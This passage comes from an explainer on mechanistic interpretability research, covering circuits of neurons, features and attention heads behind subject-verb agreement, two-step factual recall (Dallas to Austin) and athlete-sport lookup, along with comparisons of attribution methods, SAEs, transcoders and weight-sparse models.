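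The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. For each pattern, the researchers averaged every neuron's attribution score over 300 pairs of sentences and kept the highest-scoring neurons. They then tested these neurons on 40 new pairs, replacing each ablated neuron's activation with its average. The model has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, or 458,752, so 200 neurons are about 0.04 per cent of the total.

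The test on new sentences rules out random contributions, which remained a possible explanation for the 300 neurons. If each neuron's contribution were random, neurons selected on one group of sentences would have no special effect on another. The agreement neurons did have such an effect, so their importance is a stable property of the model.

Because the researchers measured a logit difference, the 200 neurons carry only the distinction between singular and plural, not everything the model needs to continue the sentence. Every sentence involves the same two values, so one small set of neurons can serve the whole task. Factual questions have thousands of different answers, and a result about agreement doesn't show that 200 neurons are enough for any one of them.

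For the pattern with "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues also examined a larger set of 500 items. Those at the subject and the word after it were mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to whether a noun is plural. Those at the last word before the verb were mostly late-layer neurons that relate to the verb's form. One neuron in layer 19, which responds to plural subjects such as "they", appears at three words and so counts as three of the 500 items.

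### Integrated gradients and RelP

The size of the set depends partly on the method of scoring. Let v be a neuron's activation on a sentence, v′ its activation on the partner sentence, and m the logit difference. With integrated gradients, the neuron's score is:

score = (v − v′) × ∫₀¹ m′(v′ + α(v − v′)) dα

Here m′ is the rate at which m changes as this neuron's activation moves from v′ to v. As in Dai and colleagues' formula, an exact integral would equal the change in m from replacing one activation with the other. Each step of the estimate needs its own backward pass to compute gradients.

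RelP replaces the integral with one gradient, taken in a simplified version of the model:

score = (v − v′) × ∂m(simplified model)/∂v

In this simplified model, RelP freezes part of each nonlinear operation:

| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Each number in the residual stream divided by a measure of the stream's overall size | The overall size |
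| SiLU, the nonlinear function in the MLP | x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | σ(x) |
| Attention | A sum of vectors from earlier positions, each multiplied by an attention weight | The attention weights |

One nonlinear step remains. In a gated MLP like Llama's, a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the stream, g and r, with the SiLU applied to the first:

activation = σ(g) × g × r

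Suppose g is 2 and r is 3. Then σ(g) is about 0.88 and the activation is about 5.3. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 5.3 for g and another 5.3 for r, which is twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever two such readings are multiplied. Without this "half rule", a path through ten MLP layers would receive about a thousand times too much credit. With it, the contributions at any one stage of the simplified model add up to the output. (Arora and colleagues call this property "completeness" as well, but it has nothing to do with the ablation test of the same name.)

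The figure of 200 neurons comes from RelP, which did better than integrated gradients in almost every comparison on the agreement task. RelP's simplifications can't have inflated the result, because the researchers used them only to choose the neurons and ran the ablations on the original model. They think integrated gradients did worse partly because it estimates the integral imprecisely.

Evidence from other tasks is mostly favourable. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues developed the method at about the same time, and in *RelP* (2025) they compared its scores with the measured effects of activation patching in eight models. The scores matched those effects better than ordinary gradient scores did, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. On a benchmark that Arora and colleagues also tried, whose units are attention heads and whole MLP layers, RelP's average score only equalled that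 of a simpler gradient method, so its advantage may depend on the unit.

### Activations or outputs

Many researchers concluded that neurons were the wrong unit because earlier studies had found that circuits made of neurons were large. According to Arora and colleagues, those studies treated the outputs of each MLP layer as its neurons, instead of the activations inside the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, each MLP layer has 14,336 activations, but its output is a single vector of 4,096 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream.

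When both kinds of unit were scored with integrated gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output numbers, even though there were 3.5 times as many activations to choose from.

An invented layer with four output numbers shows how this can happen. Only one neuron is active, with an activation of 2 and an output vector of (½, ½, ½, ½), so the layer's output is (1, 1, 1, 1). Suppose the direction that favours "are" over "is" is also (½, ½, ½, ½). The neuron adds 2 to the logit difference. For this same computation, counting activations gives one carrier, and counting output numbers gives four, each adding 0.5. One rotation of the output axes would reduce the second count to one, and another could change it again.

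The output's axes are arbitrary in this way, whereas the activations' axes form a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues suggest that this explains the 100-fold gap, and their attribution scores are consistent with that. The activations' scores are more spread out and include more extreme values, so a few of the highest cover more of the total effect. The highest-scoring activations also come from all depths of the model, while the highest-scoring output numbers are concentrated in the last two layers.

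They also compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits, but with RelP the two were about the same size. The comparison favored the SAEs because of how it treated their errors. An SAE only approximates a layer's output, and a circuit could include the SAE's entire error at a given place as one item. That item can contain any amount of information the SAE failed to capture, and neurons have no equivalent.

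The results were similar in Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They also held when the researchers scored neurons without the partner sentences, using zero as the baseline.

A small set of neurons can still have a complicated structure. When Arora and colleagues looked for the important connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. Two hundred neurons may be enough to control the verb but still too many for a person to follow what they do.

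### From Dallas to Austin

To test factual recall, Arora and colleagues gave the chat version of the same Llama model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They took the question from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), whose *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* studied it in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To answer it, a model has to work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, unless it has learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin.

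The researchers added up the five highest logits for the next token and used RelP to attribute this sum to the MLP neurons. They kept every neuron with a score of at least 0.5 per cent of the sum. The Dallas question gave 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 by hand whose automatically written descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
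|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | No description given |
| Say a capital | 4 | Text about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

Few of these neurons are specific to the fact. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mostly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron mentions a word ending that "Austin" doesn't have. If the descriptions are right, the model reaches "Austin" by combining neurons that are also useful for many other answers.

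To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in each one by a factor between −4 and 4, a technique called steering. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer to one that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. These experiments are good evidence of how a group can affect the answer, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed to the original one, because a factor of −4 may put neurons in a state they never reach in ordinary use.

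One neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, had an effect by itself. It is active on all 50 questions, and its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, and on most questions this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

This single neuron determines only whether the model names a capital or a state, and it does this for every state. Other neurons must therefore determine which capital the model names. The count is one if it includes only the neurons a researcher needs to change to alter the answer, and 257 if it includes every neuron that contributes more than a chosen amount to the answer.

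Other tasks don't always have such a neuron. When the researchers asked for opposites of words in nine languages, they found neurons for particular languages and for meanings such as "hot", but none that stood for "opposite" in every prompt. Addition gave cleaner results. Across 10,000 sums, one neuron in layer 21 contributed almost only when the answer ended in 1. Its automatically generated description mentions the word "and" in lists, but not last digits.

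That mismatch is a problem for the 23 neurons too, because the researchers chose them by their descriptions. They also knew which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found and had 257 neurons to choose from, so it is less surprising that some fitted those groups.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-picking with an automatic procedure that groups neurons if they respond to the same words in the prompt and have similar effects on the possible answers. One language model writes a description of each group, and another uses it to predict the group's effects on the answers. For eight groups in the capitals task, the correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.81 with the model's descriptions and 0.65 with descriptions written by people. Descriptions of the words each group responds to did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them. These results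 make it less likely that the groups exist only in the researchers' interpretation, although the researchers still choose the number of groups.

### What 257 leaves out

The 257 items include no attention heads, although some heads must carry the information from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. RelP also treats attention weights as constants, so it gives a neuron no credit for making a head attend to "Dallas".

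The agreement tests have the same gap. When Arora and colleagues ablate all MLP neurons outside the selected set, the attention heads still run. The heads also run in the baseline, where every MLP neuron is ablated, and the faithfulness formula subtracts that baseline. Faithfulness therefore measures how much of the MLP neurons' contribution to the logit difference the set can restore. If the heads alone produce a logit difference of 1 and the whole model produces 5, a set of neurons that brings the difference back to 5 has a faithfulness of 1, although it supplied only 4 of the 5.

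The 257 items may include the same neuron at different positions, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in every task and at many positions. Leaving them out makes sense for explaining what is special about the Dallas question, but a count of everything that contributes to "Austin" should include them. They might add many more than 12 items, since each appeared at many positions.

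The scores also can't be read as shares of a whole, because they can add up to more than 100 per cent. If each of the 257 neurons has a score of at least 0.5 per cent, their scores total more than 128 per cent of the summed logits. This can happen because a neuron that responds to Dallas may activate one that responds to Texas, which activates one that promotes Austin, and all three get credit for the same contribution. Negative scores elsewhere can also offset part of the total.

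The most important omission is a test of the whole Texas circuit, for which Arora and colleagues report no faithfulness or completeness score. They showed that about 200 neurons are nearly sufficient and nearly necessary for agreement, but for Austin they showed only that 257 pass a cut-off and that some of them can change the answer. The similar counts do not justify applying the agreement scores to the factual case.

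### The case for learned features

Many researchers would object that even a small, well-tested set of neurons uses the wrong unit. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a list of neurons will be hard to understand however short it is. The alternative is to count the features of an SAE, which approximates each activation vector x as:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The vector b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the size of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero.

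Some of the resulting features are easier to interpret than any neuron in the Texas circuit. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in pictures, although they trained the SAE only on text. Increasing or decreasing such features changes the model's output in ways that fit their meaning.

However, the SAE only approximates the model's activations. Templeton and colleagues report that their dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in these activations, which leaves up to 35 per cent as error. Neurons leave no such error, because an MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models). Arora and colleagues consider this a main reason to prefer neurons.

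Learned features also depend on the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for all capital cities, while a larger one might have separate features for European and American capitals. This is called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general feature stops responding to cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a "capital city" feature might be active for every capital except Paris because "Paris" has its own feature. Either effect could change how many features an answer appears to need. In the agreement tests on the Gemma models, however, widening the dictionary had no significant effect on circuit size.

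An SAE describes the vectors that go into or come out of an MLP layer, but not how the layer turns its input into its output. Transcoders are meant to describe that step. In *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) train a much wider MLP to imitate the original one, with a penalty that keeps most of its neurons inactive. They can then study the connections between features in the wide MLP instead of the original.

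Lindsey and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph showing which features influenced which others. In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Texas lie between those for Dallas and those for Austin. The neurons that Arora and colleagues selected follow the same steps in a different model. This suggests that the two-step route reflects how language models answer the question rather than the choice of unit, though Arora and colleagues knew what to look for.

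The two approaches have not been compared fairly on circuit size. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes the transcoder method, compares transcoder features with neurons, but Arora and colleagues point out that those neurons were chosen by activation alone. Yu and Ananiadou found that removing the most active neurons in Llama-7B did not lower the probability of the answer at all, so activation alone is a poor way to choose neurons. The agreement tests compare neurons only with SAEs. Neurons can match SAE features in number without matching cross-layer transcoders or being as easy to interpret.

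### Training a model to have small circuits

Neurons and learned features are both ways to describe a model after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI change the training instead. In an ordinary "dense" model, almost every neuron is connected to every number in the residual stream. Gao and colleagues force most of these connections to be zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a feature over many places or gather it back from them.

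They trained small models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers. In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed to a set standard when they replaced everything else in the model with its average value. They took these averages from the training data overall, so a circuit could not rely on them for information that all examples of a task share.

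The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One MLP neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text. The model then outputs the matching closing mark.

These nodes are counted differently from the items in the Texas circuit. Gao and colleagues also count each place where a component reads from or writes to the stream, so a single MLP neuron with one input and one output makes three nodes. They include parts of attention heads, which the Texas count leaves out, and they count a neuron once however many positions it acts at. The Texas circuit's 257 neurons therefore do not make it 21 times the size of this 12-node circuit.

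A better comparison is with a dense model trained on the same data to about the same accuracy. At any given level of performance on the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller, measured by number of connections. If ten neurons each take the same ten numbers as input, a dense model has 100 connections between them, while a sparse model might have 15. Part of the 16-fold difference could therefore arise even if the circuits had just as many neurons.

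Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. With the total number of weights held fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing the clear circuits, and they do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the most capable ones.

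Even so, dense models may solve some of these tasks in a similar way. In a sparse model, Gao and colleagues found a circuit that computes how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes. Both kinds of model might therefore use the same algorithm but carry it out with different numbers of parts.

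Gao and colleagues report that, for more complicated tasks, their sparsely trained models still spread concepts over several nodes that also do other work, though much less than dense models do. They suggest that a small amount of superposition may be useful even when connections are scarce, or that their models were too narrow to do without it.

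## The case that fact lookup is spread over many neurons

The most detailed argument that a fact is spread over many neurons is *Fact Finding*, a series of five Google DeepMind posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023). They studied how a model gets from a person's name to a fact about the person, a step they call lookup. A city name such as "Dallas" is usually a single token, so a model can attach facts to that token. Most people's names take at least two tokens, and one rarely identifies the person. "Adam" could belong to Adam Smith or Adam Driver, and "Smith" to Adam Smith or Will Smith. Nanda and colleagues found that lookup for these names takes several MLP layers, and they could not trace it to particular neurons or even to a single layer.

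Nanda and colleagues chose facts about people because they expected superposition there. A model can learn a grammatical task once, but there are always more facts to learn, so compressing them is useful. Compression also does little harm, because the model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token. And because names share tokens, the model has to compute an AND, producing the fact only if both the first and last names match. Nanda and colleagues guess that models like GPT-3 store more facts than they have neurons. They don't count the facts, and neither do Elhage and colleagues in their argument about people mentioned in writing.

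### From a name to a sport

The team used Pythia 2.8B, a model with 32 layers, because it was the smallest that could do the task well for many athletes. Each prompt began by stating that Tiger Woods plays golf and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players from a larger list, choosing those for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 per cent. Some of these answers could be lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random among the three sports for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, it would get about 333 right, though the 50 per cent threshold should exclude many of them.

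The circuit they found has three stages, with layers numbered from 0:

| Stage | Part of the model | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Token concatenation | Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 | Copies the first name to the position of the last name |
| Lookup | MLP layers 2 to 6, at the last name token | Turns the two names into a vector from which a linear function can read the sport |
| Extraction | A few attention heads in middle and late layers | Copies the sport to the end of the prompt |

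Much like Yu and Ananiadou's query neurons, the lookup neurons have no direct effect on the answer.

To study extraction, the Google DeepMind team took the components at the end of the prompt one at a time and replaced each one's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution when the prompt named an athlete from a different sport. Only a few replacements made much difference. The six most important attention heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, which suggests that the residual stream at that token already contained the sport. The most important, L16H20 (head 20 in layer 16), copies the sport to the end of the prompt. It also writes to the residual stream at the athlete's name, and the other five heads get much of their information from what it writes there.

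The team then replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear function, or probe, built from this head's weights:

score(sport) = u · M(x − x̄)

Here x is the stream at the last name token, x̄ is its average, M is the head's fixed matrix and u is the vocabulary vector for "baseball", "basketball" or "football". The probe's answer is the sport with the highest score. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent, which the selection of athletes guarantees, to 98 per cent, partly because the head sometimes attends to an earlier token of the name. The probe has no trained weights of its own, so it can't have memorised the athletes.

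The 98 per cent accuracy shows that one head's weights are enough to read the sport from the stream. The model may still use other heads, because accuracy depends only on which of three sports scores highest, and other heads and later MLP layers can make the right answer more probable without changing the order.

The team could simplify lookup only by removing what surrounds it. When they applied the same probe to earlier layers, its accuracy was already about 90 per cent at layer 6. It dropped only a little when they gave the model nothing but the athlete's name, so the model looks up the sport even when nobody has asked about sport. Replacing the output of all attention heads from layer 2 onwards with averages, in addition to removing the rest of the prompt, still left 85 per cent accuracy at layer 6 and up to 94 per cent with more MLP layers included. For names of two tokens, they could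 even replace the first two layers with a sum:

input to lookup = vector for the first name + vector for the last name + constant

The simplified lookup consists of five MLP layers that take this sum and produce the sport with 86 per cent accuracy. Each layer has about 10,000 neurons, so the lookup still contains about 50,000, whereas the simplified extraction consists of three directions.

Some of this contrast comes from the task. Extraction is the same operation for every athlete and has three possible results, so a few components can serve all 1,500, as with subject-verb agreement. Lookup has to treat each name separately. The team also chose layer 6 as the boundary partly for convenience, and could have stopped at almost any layer from 4 to 15. They think the MLP layers after layer 6 mainly amplify the sport signal already produced by earlier layers.

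### One neuron, many athletes

A linear function can't do the lookup on the summed names. It would give each name a score made of one part for the first name and one for the last name, and therefore:

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If a linear function scores both real players 1 for basketball, the scores of the two invented names must also average 1. Avoiding this requires a nonlinear function, which a single neuron can provide. Let "Michael" and "Jordan" each be 1 when that name is present and 0 otherwise. Then ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1) is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for anyone who shares only one of his names.

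With one such neuron per athlete, the lookup would be a local code, with no superposition. Google DeepMind's team instead tested a version in which athletes share neurons, which they call single-step detokenisation ("detokenisation" means combining several tokens into one concept). Suppose one neuron is active for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and another for Michael Jordan and George Brett, a baseball player. Each neuron adds everything the model knows about both of its athletes. When the prompt names Jordan, the two neurons add his facts twice and those of Duncan and Brett once each. With more neurons, each shared with different athletes, Jordan's facts would stand out further from the rest.

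This scheme would work in a single MLP layer, because every neuron reads the names and adds the facts directly. If the model used it, the five layers would work in parallel. To test this, the team cut the connection between each pair of MLP layers, so that the later layer received the earlier one's average output while the extracting heads still received the real output. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2, so the later layers seem to depend on something the earlier ones compute. However, layer 2 might only change each name in a fixed way, for example by doubling the vector for the last name. Later neurons could rely on that change without any real intermediate step, and cutting the connection would still lower performance.

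The scheme also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan, including his sport, his league, his playing number, the state where he went to college and the film *Space Jam*. They replaced the activation of each neuron in layers 2 to 6 with its average at the "Jordan" token, one at a time, and recorded the change in the log probability of each answer. If the same neurons matter for two facts, the two lists of changes should be correlated. The lists were almost uncorrelated for every pair except the year of Jordan's NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics. The researchers suspect that these two correlate because both answers are years.

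This is strong evidence, at least for Jordan, against neurons that add all of a person's facts at once, but weaker evidence that each fact depends on many neurons. Each of the nine facts might depend on only five neurons, with a different five for each fact. Even "basketball" and "NBA" showed little correlation, which is surprising for such closely related answers and may mean that much of what the team measured was noise. The team also notes that the rest of the model may compensate when one neuron is missing, which would hide that neuron's importance.

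### How much of the AND comes from the last neurons

The third test asks whether the neurons that feed the extracting head compute the AND themselves. The Google DeepMind team measured this with a quantity they call non-linear excess. Let A mean that the first name is Michael and B that the last name is Jordan, and let E be a neuron's average value over the names of a given kind:

excess = E(A and B) − E(B without A) − E(A without B) + E(neither)

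An AND gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and an OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Anything that simply adds a contribution from each name gives 0. The AND neuron described above shows what happens when the ReLU is applied:

| Name | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 |
| Keith Jordan | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 0 | 0 |
| Keith Smith | −1 | 0 |
| Excess | 0 | 1 |

The excess rises from 0 to 1, so this neuron computes the AND. A neuron that only amplified an AND from an earlier layer would already have an excess before its nonlinear function. (Pythia uses a GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that can also compute an approximate AND.)

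The team took about 100 first names and 100 last names from their athletes and ran the model on all 10,000 or so combinations. For each athlete, they kept the neurons whose excess rose at the GELU, counting any negative excess before the GELU as zero. They multiplied each rise by the neuron's direct effect on the sport through L16H20 and summed the results. If single-step detokenisation were right, this sum would account for nearly all of the excess that reaches the probe, but the median share was about 23 per cent. Many of the neurons that feed the head must therefore be using an AND that earlier neurons have computed.

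The researchers consider this strong evidence against single-step detokenisation, but they are wary of relying on it too heavily because the measure is a difference of differences and they made many subjective choices about which neurons to include and how to combine them. They report that other choices gave similar results, and that the share stayed far below 100 per cent when they tried to correct for one doubtful choice, the treatment of negative values.

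### Hash and lookup

If the layers do build on one another, the early ones might prepare the name for the later ones. The Google DeepMind team proposed that the first MLP layers act somewhat like a hash function, which turns similar inputs into outputs with no visible similarity. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" would get nearly orthogonal vectors despite sharing a first name. Later neurons could then use these vectors to look up facts. For example, the input vector of a "plays baseball" neuron could be the sum of the hashed vectors of all baseball players. The neuron would be active for those players but not for every mixture of their names.

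This hypothesis, unlike single-step detokenisation, allows different neurons to look up different facts about the same person. For example, a "Chicago" neuron and a "basketball" neuron could each respond to Jordan's hashed vector. Its strict form also predicts that the hashing layers contain no information about sport and process famous and invented names in the same way.

Both predictions failed. The team trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the athletes and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was about 50 per cent on the summed names, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, presumably because some name tokens already suggest a sport. It then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. MLP layers also produced longer output vectors for known names than for unknown ones, even in layer 1, before lookup begins.

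The evidence in favour is that the early layers do destroy the additive structure of names. Take two athletes, A and B, and swap their last names to get C and D. If an MLP layer were linear, the outputs for A and B would have the same sum as those for C and D. The team therefore computed:

|MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C) − MLP(D)| / |MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C′) − MLP(D′)|

C′ and D′ are unrelated, unknown names. A value of 0 means the layer preserves the additive structure, and a value of 1 means "Michael Duncan" has no more in common with Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan than any unknown name does. Most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Any nonlinear layer would score above zero, but layers with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training apparently increased the effect. The result was about the same when the team started with unknown names, as one would expect from hashing.

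None of this shows that hashing is the main function of these layers. The researchers favour a partial version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers mostly hash but also carry some information about sport, which later layers strengthen. They admit that this version is extremely hard to falsify, since it fits a smooth rise in accuracy and would also fit a sudden one.

### The baseball neuron

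The Google DeepMind team did find one neuron with a clear connection to a sport. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen other athlete 89.3 per cent of the time, a measure known as ROC AUC. Through attention head L16H20, it raises the logit of "baseball" and lowers that of "football".

The neuron also has a causal effect on the answer. The model's loss, the average of −log p for the correct answer, was 0.167 on baseball players. It rose to 0.284 when the team replaced the neuron's activation with its average, and to 0.559 when they set it to zero. These losses correspond to typical probabilities for "baseball" of about 85, 75 and 57 per cent. One neuron out of some 50,000 has a considerable effect, though the size of the effect depends on the value that replaces its activation. Without the neuron, "baseball" is still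 typically the most likely answer, so other neurons must also carry much of the information.

The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal already in the stream, because its input vector overlaps with its own output vector (a cosine of 0.456) and with the direction that raises "baseball" through the head (0.22). After the team removed these directions from the neuron's input, its ROC AUC was still 83 per cent, so it must also use other information.

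They wanted to know whether that information was about individual players. They removed from each athlete's vector everything that a combination of the other athletes' vectors could reproduce, and the neuron still separated baseball players from the rest with a ROC AUC of about 60 per cent, where 50 is chance. They were excited by this at first but later decided that it proved little, because some of the shared baseball signal can survive the removal if each vector also contains a lot of noise.

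The neuron is probably polysemantic. In news articles it was active in passages about baseball and, to some extent, cricket, but on Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the Google DeepMind post suggested that the response to "goal" may be related to the baseball response, because the neuron suppresses American football, which has no goalkeepers. The team did not investigate this in detail.

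### What a failed search can show

The Google DeepMind team say they "mostly failed" to explain how the lookup works. They rejected one specific scheme and the strict form of another, but did not test many others. Their experiments also don't measure how few neurons would be enough, because none of them gives a faithfulness score for a small set of lookup neurons. A few hundred neurons spread across five layers could score well and still be very hard to explain.

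Nanda and colleagues offer a general reason to expect fact lookup to be spread over many neurons. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so the model has to memorise each fact separately. Training can find many ways to store a table of unrelated facts, and nothing favours the ones that people can interpret. A neuron for each person would be easy to interpret but would use neurons inefficiently.

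The researchers add that small networks trained to memorise random labels for pairs of integers were no easier to interpret. This would be useful support, because the researchers know all the data in such a network. But they told a reader who asked about the experiments that they had left them out because the results were uniformly negative, so nobody else can assess the experiments.

Their conclusion covers one model and one relation. They expect other cases of recognising a name and recalling a fact to work the same way, but say that recall with several steps, which the Dallas question requires, may not. They recommend that later research treat the early layers as a table that turns a name into a vector, and study how the rest of the model uses that vector.

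Neel Nanda, who led the project, later reviewed it on the page of the first post. He calls the results "fairly negative" and takes them as a reason to try other approaches, such as transcoders, instead of reverse-engineering every neuron. He still ranks the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusts most, though he admits he is biased. He says he has seen little work that builds on it.

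### A neuron for each entity

Newer research supports the outline of the circuit. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how twelve models put together words that are split into several tokens. A few attention heads pass a signal from the preceding token to the last one, and the MLP in layer 1 combines it with the token already there. This happens mostly in the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers. Pythia follows the same order of steps, but joining the pieces of a word is not the same as recalling a fact. In Pythia, replacing the output of MLP layer 1 with its average reduced sport-lookup accuracy by only about four percentage points.

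The strongest challenge to the distributed view comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for "entity cells", single neurons that respond to one person, place or thing, which is close to the neuron-per-person scheme that Nanda and colleagues thought inefficient. They took 200 well-known entities and gave seven models phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they measured how far each neuron's activation was from its usual value, in standard deviations. Calling this z, they scored each neuron by:

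stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The score uses the mean and standard deviation across the different phrases, so it favours neurons that respond strongly and consistently to the entity. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top-scoring neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99 per cent of the entities.

The researchers then multiplied each neuron's activation by negative numbers. Multiplying the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12 per cent of its original level, on a scale based on log probabilities, while recall of facts about Trump stayed at 99.6 per cent. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly specific effect, including those for Dallas and Texas. Multiplying by a negative number is a harsher intervention than ablation, because it adds the opposite of the neuron's output instead of just removing it.

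Yona and colleagues also tested whether one neuron could be sufficient. They replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity's vector, and activated the entity's neuron. The correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens for 63.3 per cent of the 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name. With the average vector alone, or with another entity's neuron, the figure was 1.8 per cent. However, the researchers tuned the strength of the activation separately for each entity, using whichever setting up to 200 worked best. The result shows that a single neuron can direct the model to a particular entity's facts, but not that the model normally relies on that neuron alone. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to "distributed factual circuits".

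It is also unclear whether all of these neurons represent entities. The same neuron ranked first for Madrid and for the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another ranked first for Troy and for Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, so these two neurons may respond to the word rather than to the entity. But the neuron for Paris was the same when the name appeared in other scripts, and most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling.

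The main limit is that the effect is much weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Neurons with a specific effect when suppressed (of 200) | Of these, entities whose answers the researchers could restore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The last column allows up to five neurons per entity, although in Qwen2.5-7B one neuron was enough for 74 of the 75. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model Arora and colleagues used to study the capitals, both tests succeeded for only 5 of the 200 entities.

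Yona and colleagues did not test Pythia. A strong entity cell for Michael Jordan in layers 2 to 6 should have affected several of his nine facts at once, and the Google DeepMind team saw no sign of one. They did not run that test on layers 0 and 1, where many of Qwen's entity cells are. The two studies may disagree because the models differ, because the researchers searched different layers, or because replacing a neuron with its average is too mild a change to produce the effect that multiplying it by −3 does.

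## How many attention heads contribute to the answer

Attention heads need to be counted separately from neurons because a model has far fewer heads, and each one is much larger. Llama-7B has 1,024 heads and 352,256 MLP neurons.

### Ten heads out of a thousand

The strongest evidence that only a few heads matter comes from Yu and Ananiadou. For each of their six types of answer, such as languages or capitals, they ranked the heads with the same log-probability score they used for neurons. They then set the top 1 per cent to zero (7 heads in GPT-2-large and 10 in Llama-7B). The correct token's probability fell on average by 53.3 per cent in GPT-2-large and 48.2 per cent in Llama-7B. For semantically unrelated types of answer, the falls were only 9.5 and 8.7 per cent.

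This is better evidence than their experiment with 300 neurons for two reasons. They chose those neurons separately for each sentence, whereas one set of heads had to work for every sentence of its type. The small effect on unrelated answers also shows that zeroing the heads didn't simply break the model.

However, different facts, and even different types of answer, share these heads. Head 12 in layer 23 of Llama-7B ranked among the top five for languages, capitals and countries. Zeroing the ten heads chosen for any one of these three types lowered the probability of answers of all three types by 33 to 61 per cent. In some cases, zeroing another type's heads lowered the probability more than zeroing the type's own. Zeroing the heads for any of these three types lowered the probability of colours, months or numbers by at most 21 per cent, and vice versa. The heads seem to help with geographical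 answers in general.

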